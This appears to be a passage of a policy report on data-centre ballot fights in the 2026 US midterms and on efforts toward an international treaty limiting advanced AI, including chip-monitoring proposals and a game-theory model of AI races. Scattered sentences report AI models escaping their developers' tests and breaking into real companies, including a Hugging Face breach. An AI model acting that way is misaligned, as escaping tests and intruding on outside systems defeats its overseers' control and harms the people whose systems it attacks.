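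The accord could also weaken the case for a law by giving legislators a reason to wait to see whether voluntary measures work, as the NIH guidelines may have done in the 1970s. NIH could withhold grants from researchers who ignored its guidelines, but the White House Accord gives the government no comparable way to punish a company that breaks its promises. If companies hire competent auditors and Congress can see the auditors' findings, the accord may instead make mandatory audits easier to pass, because companies could no longer argue that audits are impractical.

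## Data centres and the 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in 41 local contests decided questions about data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. The side opposing development won 40. On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Yet when the polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1%. None of the 41 measures dealt with how companies train or test their models, so people were voting on data centres that might be built near them, and hardly at all on the worry about AI that most Americans share.

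### What residents objected to

Opinion turned against data centres quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% of people supported building them and 42% opposed it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community. The wording may explain part of the gap, since people often accept in general what they would refuse near their homes. But when Annenberg asked the same question twice, a few months apart in 2026, local opposition rose by 12 points.

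Residents worried about how much electricity, water and land data centres use, and about noise from their cooling systems and generators, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words. They report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned their quality of life.

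Electricity bills, which campaigns talked about most, may matter less than they seem to. *On data centers local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes a poll in which the apparent link between electricity prices and opposition to data centres shrank by about half once the analysis included pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. But this is a broad category, and people who already dislike a project will probably say it would make life worse.

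Some of these harms are much easier to check than others. A permit shows how much land a project will take, and a neighbour with a sound meter can measure the noise. A utility can meter the water a data centre uses, but whether a nearby well runs dry also depends on the weather and the aquifer. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, said ranchers everywhere told him they feared for their water supplies. His account is good evidence of their fears, but not of how much water they have lost.

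Higher bills are the hardest harm to attribute to data centres. Fuel prices and grid repairs also raise bills, and regulators decide how much of the cost of new power lines falls on households. Outsiders often lack basic figures too. David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, is considering making developers disclose more about their water and energy use.

### Forty contests out of 41

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of these 40 votes were advisory.

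Ohio had 21 of the contests. In Grove City, voters gave themselves a veto over any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water daily. If an average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, the electricity limit equals the use of

20,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.2 kilowatts ≈ 17,000 homes.

Voters in Wilmington refused four times to rezone residential land for industrial use, a change that would have allowed data centres there. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, required a public vote on a proposed data centre if it would cost more than $450 million. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for several kinds of development, including data centres. They may have done so more because they objected to the extra procedure than because they supported data centres.

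The 40 wins overstate opposition in the country as a whole, because opponents tend to force a vote where they are already organised. But voters also rejected all 13 measures that favoured development, and opposition came from both parties. In the Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

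In several of these votes, people acted on a harm they expected, as campaigners for frontier AI laws ask legislators to do. Wilmington's voters refused to rezone land that had no data centre on it, and Janesville's set conditions for a project that had not been built. But these voters could learn from towns that already had data centres, and they knew exactly where the next one would go. They could also stop it themselves, whereas few voters can do much about how a company in San Francisco tests its models.

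### How AI could drive 1% of votes, or 56%

Three polls taken around the election seem to contradict one another.

| Poll | Subject | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | AI data centres | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI | Say what drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |
| Exit polls, November | AI data centres | Say how much of a factor they were | 56% called them a major factor |

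The NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave his firm's result at a public discussion described in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The 56% figure is in Mathis's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

The first question forced people to choose, and Cygnal's seems to have done so too. The exit polls let voters call as many things a major factor as they liked. Consider a voter who is angry about prices and thinks a data centre will raise her electricity bill. Asked for one reason, she says prices, and the data centre disappears from the results. Asked directly about data centres, she says they were a major factor. Both answers are true. If everyone in NBC's 3% also belonged to the exit polls' 56%, then only about

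3 ÷ 56 ≈ 5%

of the people who called data centres a major factor would have put them first. The two polls questioned different people, so this is only a rough guide.

The polls also asked about different things. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026) reposted a headline that summarised the exit poll result as "56% Cite AI in Vote", but a person can object to a noisy data centre without having an opinion on AI safety. Voters who called data centres a major factor could also have been for or against them, although CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having one nearby.

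The single-choice questions measure salience better because they make people weigh an issue against others. Like the pre-election polls, they show that AI was a low priority. But they can miss an issue that matters a little to many people, and candidates in close races have reason to care about those people too.

### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors had prepared for this election by giving money, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

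The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First's most expensive contest was a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who opposed safety rules.

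In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living. Andrews won. Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, so party explains the results better than which side of the AI debate paid for their advertisements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

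Campaigns spent far more on the subject than the AI networks did. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that they spent over $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. It is unclear how much these advertisements helped. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

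### A Democratic victory with many causes

In NBC's exit polls, voters were most concerned about the economy and preferred Democrats on that and nearly every other issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*). Climate Power, an advocacy group, published a poll giving Democrats a 21-point lead on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*). Because Democrats led on nearly every issue, their lead on data centres is weak evidence that the issue won them the election.

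Garofalo (2026), who opposes data centres, concedes in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party were all reasons to expect a Democratic victory, though few people expected one so large. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

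Newsweek's evidence for an AI effect is that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records favouring rapid AI adoption. That figure means little without the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans had such records, a random group of 15 would include

0.80 × 15 = 12

of them anyway. The 80% is invented, but any high share would have the same effect.

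Data centres probably helped Democrats slightly, because they gave candidates a local example of the high prices that voters were already angry about. But people who voted for a candidate because of that argument could not use the same vote to make clear what they wanted on audits or emergency shutdowns.

### What the winners say they will do

The clearest plans concern data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of 34 winning governors favoured stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Crowley came to support a moratorium during his campaign, under pressure from his Republican opponent, and said he would end Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centres. Since the election, he has discussed requiring community support for new projects and protecting households from data centres' energy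 costs.

The industry expects Democrats in Congress to question its executives at hearings and to undo Republican efforts to block state AI laws, according to Time reporting that Mathis quotes. Democratic leaders have not adopted these aims as a programme. The nearest thing to a commitment on frontier AI is Ted Lieu's promotion of his Kill Switch Act as he prepares to join the House leadership. President Trump can also veto bills that the new Congress passes.

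Some of the strongest proposals come from outside the Democratic leadership. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. On November 11, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support the idea. Industry representatives warn that towns would lose tax revenue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, opposes a national ban because some places want the investment.

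### Do data centre fights help AI safety?

People who expect the backlash to spread can cite voters' comments about data centres. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the centres "soulless", and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. The voters Mamo heard complained more about losing control of a changing world than about any particular use of AI. Persily thinks such anxieties shape opinion about data centres, though he warns against treating objections about water and bills as irrational. Cygnal's respondents seldom named AI as the reason for their vote, but they listed AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

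Some politicians already connect data centres with AI risk. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to pause AI development for the safety of humanity. A national moratorium on data centres could slow frontier AI by limiting computing power, whatever its supporters' reasons. Governor Hochul of New York signed the first state moratorium, according to the same article. She has also signed the RAISE Act, so she has supported regulating AI models as well as data centres.

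The backlash arguably diverts attention from safety, because companies and politicians can easily respond to it without changing the models. Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds data centres and asked lawmakers for clear rules on construction. A company can pay for its own power lines and still refuse an independent audit. If one town bans a data centre, the company can build it in another and train the same model there. Politico, also quoted by Mathis, expects the election to make construction more expensive but not to stop it.

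Linking AI safety to opposition to data centres could also lose some Republican votes for safety rules. On Newsweek's scale, where 1 is most sceptical of AI and 5 most supportive, Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties are close on safety and regulation. A Republican who would accept mandatory audits might reject them in a bill that also restricts data centres.

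So far, the evidence that the backlash made politicians pay attention to AI is stronger than the evidence that it won support for any particular safety rule. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wants Congress to use that attention to create comprehensive oversight, with an agency that can evaluate AI systems before release. The ballot measures do not show how such an agency would work. Grove City's voters can measure land and water use, but the agency would need access to a company's models and people able to test them.

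## Building support for an international agreement on advanced AI

A national law needs the consent of one country's government. An agreement to limit advanced AI would need several governments to judge the danger serious at the same time, and each would have to expect the others to comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and Chinese leaders would each accept strict limits in three years out of ten, and that one government's views have no bearing on the other's. Both would be willing in the same year only

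0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the time. An event that alarmed both governments at once would make that overlap more likely, so some advocates want a treaty text ready before one happens.

By early December 2026, governments had signed declarations about advanced AI but had not agreed on any binding international limits. Neither the United States nor China had signed the November Paris declaration on the most capable models, and limits would have little effect without those two countries.

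### What a treaty might contain

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Nate Soares leads. It would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how.

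They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a company elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead the agreement and press others to join.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a company may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
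|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

The agreement's ceiling is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws impose duties above their thresholds rather than banning training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would forbid another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

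A fixed ceiling would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The draft's authors cite an estimate that the computing required falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would in two years need

10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴,

and would soon fit under the ceiling. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI. Its authors concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

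Verification would depend mainly on monitoring computer chips, since training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

Governments could also request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections per country per year, the number the Americans long demanded in the test ban talks. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory, though both would still have their own spies and satellites.

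If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. Governments sometimes take such actions without a treaty, but a clause authorising these actions in advance would be hard to get through any legislature.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they outline a gradual path. It starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

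### How the limits would end

Governments will want to know how they could leave an agreement on advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before governments can safely loosen the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

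A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would need to be able to respond in time.

More governments would probably sign Finke's version, but it would restrain them less. Finke acknowledges that companies could spend the five years preparing for the limits to expire. A government that wanted to resume the race might also refuse every proposed condition. The longer draft would restrain governments more, but they may never join if leaving means giving up their most valuable computers.

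Finke also considers loosening the limits once AI stops causing harmful incidents. He doubts that a period without incidents under restrictions would show that unrestricted development is safe, because the restrictions may have prevented the incidents (a form of the preparedness paradox). Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

### When pausing pays

Critics of a moratorium say that no country would stop, because its rival would then win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether countries would stop depends on how much their governments fear losing control of the technology.

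Their model has two states, and each chooses to race or to pause. One of them eventually builds superintelligence. If it does so safely, it receives a payoff of 1 and its rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If it loses control, both states receive −*C*, where *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. A state's expected payoff is

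chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is the chance that its own system would be safe (0.85 if it races, 1 if it pauses) and *r* is the same for its rival.

Racing improves the odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on σ, which stands for uncertainty about whether and how anyone could build superintelligence. The lower σ is, the more a burst of speed decides the outcome. For two equally capable states with σ = 0.1, a state that races against a paused rival wins with a probability of

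1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−0.15 ÷ 0.1)) ≈ 0.82,

instead of 0.50.

Now suppose that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 0.50, an even chance of a safe win. If leaders think losing control would be as bad as winning would be good (*C* = 1), racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1) ≈ 0.57,

so they race. If they come to think it would be three times as bad (*C* = 3), racing is worth only

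0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3) ≈ 0.33,

and they do better to pause. The best choice changes at a *C* of about 1.59. The table adds the payoffs when the rival races.

| Perceived cost | This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| *C* = 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| *C* = 3 | Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

At the lower cost, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. At the higher cost, each should do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause at *C* = 2, 48% at *C* = 3, and 20% at *C* = 5. Fear can therefore make up for some lack of trust, and inspections matter most when leaders are worried but not terrified. If a state is certain that its rival will race, it should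 pause only when *C* is above about 8.9.

When one state is far ahead, the model can give a different result. The leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other state races because it otherwise has little chance of winning.

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important being what a pause means. In the model, two paused states still have an even chance of safely winning the prize, which is why pausing is worth 0.50. A ban lasting decades would delay that prize for both, so the model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be under the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted.

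The threshold for *C* also depends on the 15% risk. If leaders believed the risk was 5% but expected the same gain in speed, *C* would have to exceed about 6.8 before they preferred to pause. With the risk at 15%, if the loser kept 30% of the prize (*W* = 0.7), the threshold would fall from 1.59 to about 0.81. Convincing a rival that it would keep some power if it lost could therefore help as much as making it more afraid of AI.

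Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single actor that chooses once, though they acknowledge that American presidents must consider elections every four years. Their evidence that the perceived cost is rising is weaker than the model. It consists mainly of expert statements, early polls and the government action that followed in 2023 and 2024. But American concern about extinction was no higher in mid-2025 than in late 2023, and President Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order they cite. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The model can help work out what leaders would have to believe, but it is not evidence that they hold those beliefs.

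### Public opinion in seven countries

The best comparison of public preferences is a survey experiment from December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

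People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each.

| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Preferred level of rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | International |
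| United States | 5.40 | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | International |
| India | 4.77 | International |

The two countries whose consent matters most are the only two where people did not prefer international rules. This obstacle is less serious than it looks because the experiment forced people to choose between proposals. When they rated proposals one at a time, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint across the seven countries combined. Chinese respondents who prefer national rules may therefore still accept a treaty.

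Chinese respondents leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. Some may also have answered cautiously because their government already favours strong state control of AI. Across all seven countries, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs preferred safety by a margin 8.5 points smaller than people with none of these. Anyone who hopes to build an agreement by persuading elites may therefore find them somewhat less receptive.

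Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about superintelligence or a ban on building it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling for the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Like other questions about a pause, this one gives respondents a reason to agree. Finke notes that evidence on public support for limiting AI development is sparse outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain. Chinese public support for an actual treaty is largely unknown, and Chinese leaders do not have to win competitive elections in any case.

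### Paris, Bridgetown and Manchester

Governments issued a series of statements after the summer's incidents. On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting.

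The companies promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to develop common methods for evaluating models and to share information about serious "AI control incidents". Those promises match what went wrong that summer, when models escaped from companies' own tests. But companies need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

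Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should build cooperation through two UN bodies, a forum where every country can discuss AI rules and a scientific panel that would give them all the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

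Shared evidence could help governments reach similar judgements of the danger. But the summit also showed that many countries want something in return for their support. Participants asked for regional pools of computing power for poorer countries, as African governments have asked for vaccines in the pandemic talks. Countries that cannot build frontier models have less power to delay an AI agreement, though the draft by Scher and colleagues would eventually need almost all of them to help track chips.

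On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
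- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would cap the size or ability of a model. The G20 is still a promising place to negotiate, because the United States and China are both members. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international deal before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This plan may delay rules at home. Domestic rules can come before a treaty, as they did when the United States banned most CFC spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

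### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Three years later, after models had broken into real companies, neither signed the Paris Call. The US had not withdrawn from the discussion, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting. The requests in the Paris Call also went further than those in the Bletchley Declaration, which may partly explain why the two countries did not sign. Still, the incidents did not make the two leading AI powers more willing to sign such declarations.

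President Trump has rejected a slowdown and prefers the voluntary White House Accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. The article also reports that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

China has supported international cooperation on AI in general terms, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for it. But Chinese companies are also racing to build advanced AI. In September 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence the next month, American opponents cited his announcement as evidence that China would not stop. Chinese officials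 could likewise cite Trump's refusal to slow down as evidence that the United States would not stop.

### Wait for a shock or build support now

Scher and colleagues want a draft agreement ready because leaders who suddenly become alarmed will need something to negotiate from. Governments built the test ban and ozone treaties on earlier proposals, which supports the researchers' case. Preparing a text takes few resources, and research on how to track chips would also be useful for a weaker agreement.

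Relying on a shock to build support is much riskier. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once a company has trained one, governments would have to control how people use it as well as limit training. In the meantime, chips spread to more countries and governments may build secret facilities. By the time a shock persuaded leaders to accept an agreement, inspectors might no longer be able to enforce it.

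A shock could also speed up the race. Suppose an incident doubles the perceived cost of losing control in the model by Roussel and colleagues, from *C* = 1 to *C* = 2. If nothing else changes, a state with a paused rival should stop racing, because racing is now worth 0.45 and pausing 0.50. But the incident may also convince leaders that superintelligence is within reach. If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, racing is worth 0.52 even at the higher cost, and the state keeps racing. Some people reacted to the Hugging Face breach by admiring what the models could do.

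Governments may also blame a rival for an incident. If a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, many Americans would have suspected Beijing of ordering it. Officials have to respond before investigations finish. Burnham thought AI tools had probably made possible a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but British investigators were still working out its cause when he announced his compact. An incident can wreck a nearly complete agreement, as the shooting down of the U-2 spy plane did during the test ban talks in 1960.

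Campaigners who begin with present harms can win over more governments. At the same Paris forum, dozens of countries signed an apparently separate declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). However, a country can largely protect its children from chatbots with its own laws, so it has little reason to negotiate limits on superintelligence for their sake. Hacking by AI agents is a better basis for a treaty, because a model that escapes from a test in one country can attack computers in another. Fear of unemployment may also help. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would slow automation, so people could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

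Persuading leaders directly has produced the quickest results. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he announced the compact. The day before, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). These warnings probably influenced his language and timing more than his basic plan. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he already wanted to broker a global agreement.

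Leaders leave office, though, and a British prime minister who is convinced of the danger cannot commit the United States or China. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there. Even a president who was privately convinced would need enough public support to win those votes. Most Americans already favour stricter rules, but few senators would expect to lose their seats for voting against a treaty.

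An agreement to report incidents looks like the most achievable first step. Guterres, Burnham and the Paris signatories all want one in some form, and governments accepted a similar duty within five months of Chernobyl. Such an agreement would not slow down any company, but if an escaped model crossed a border, a prompt warning from the government of the country it came from would help the other country recognise the escape as an accident rather than treat it as an attack.
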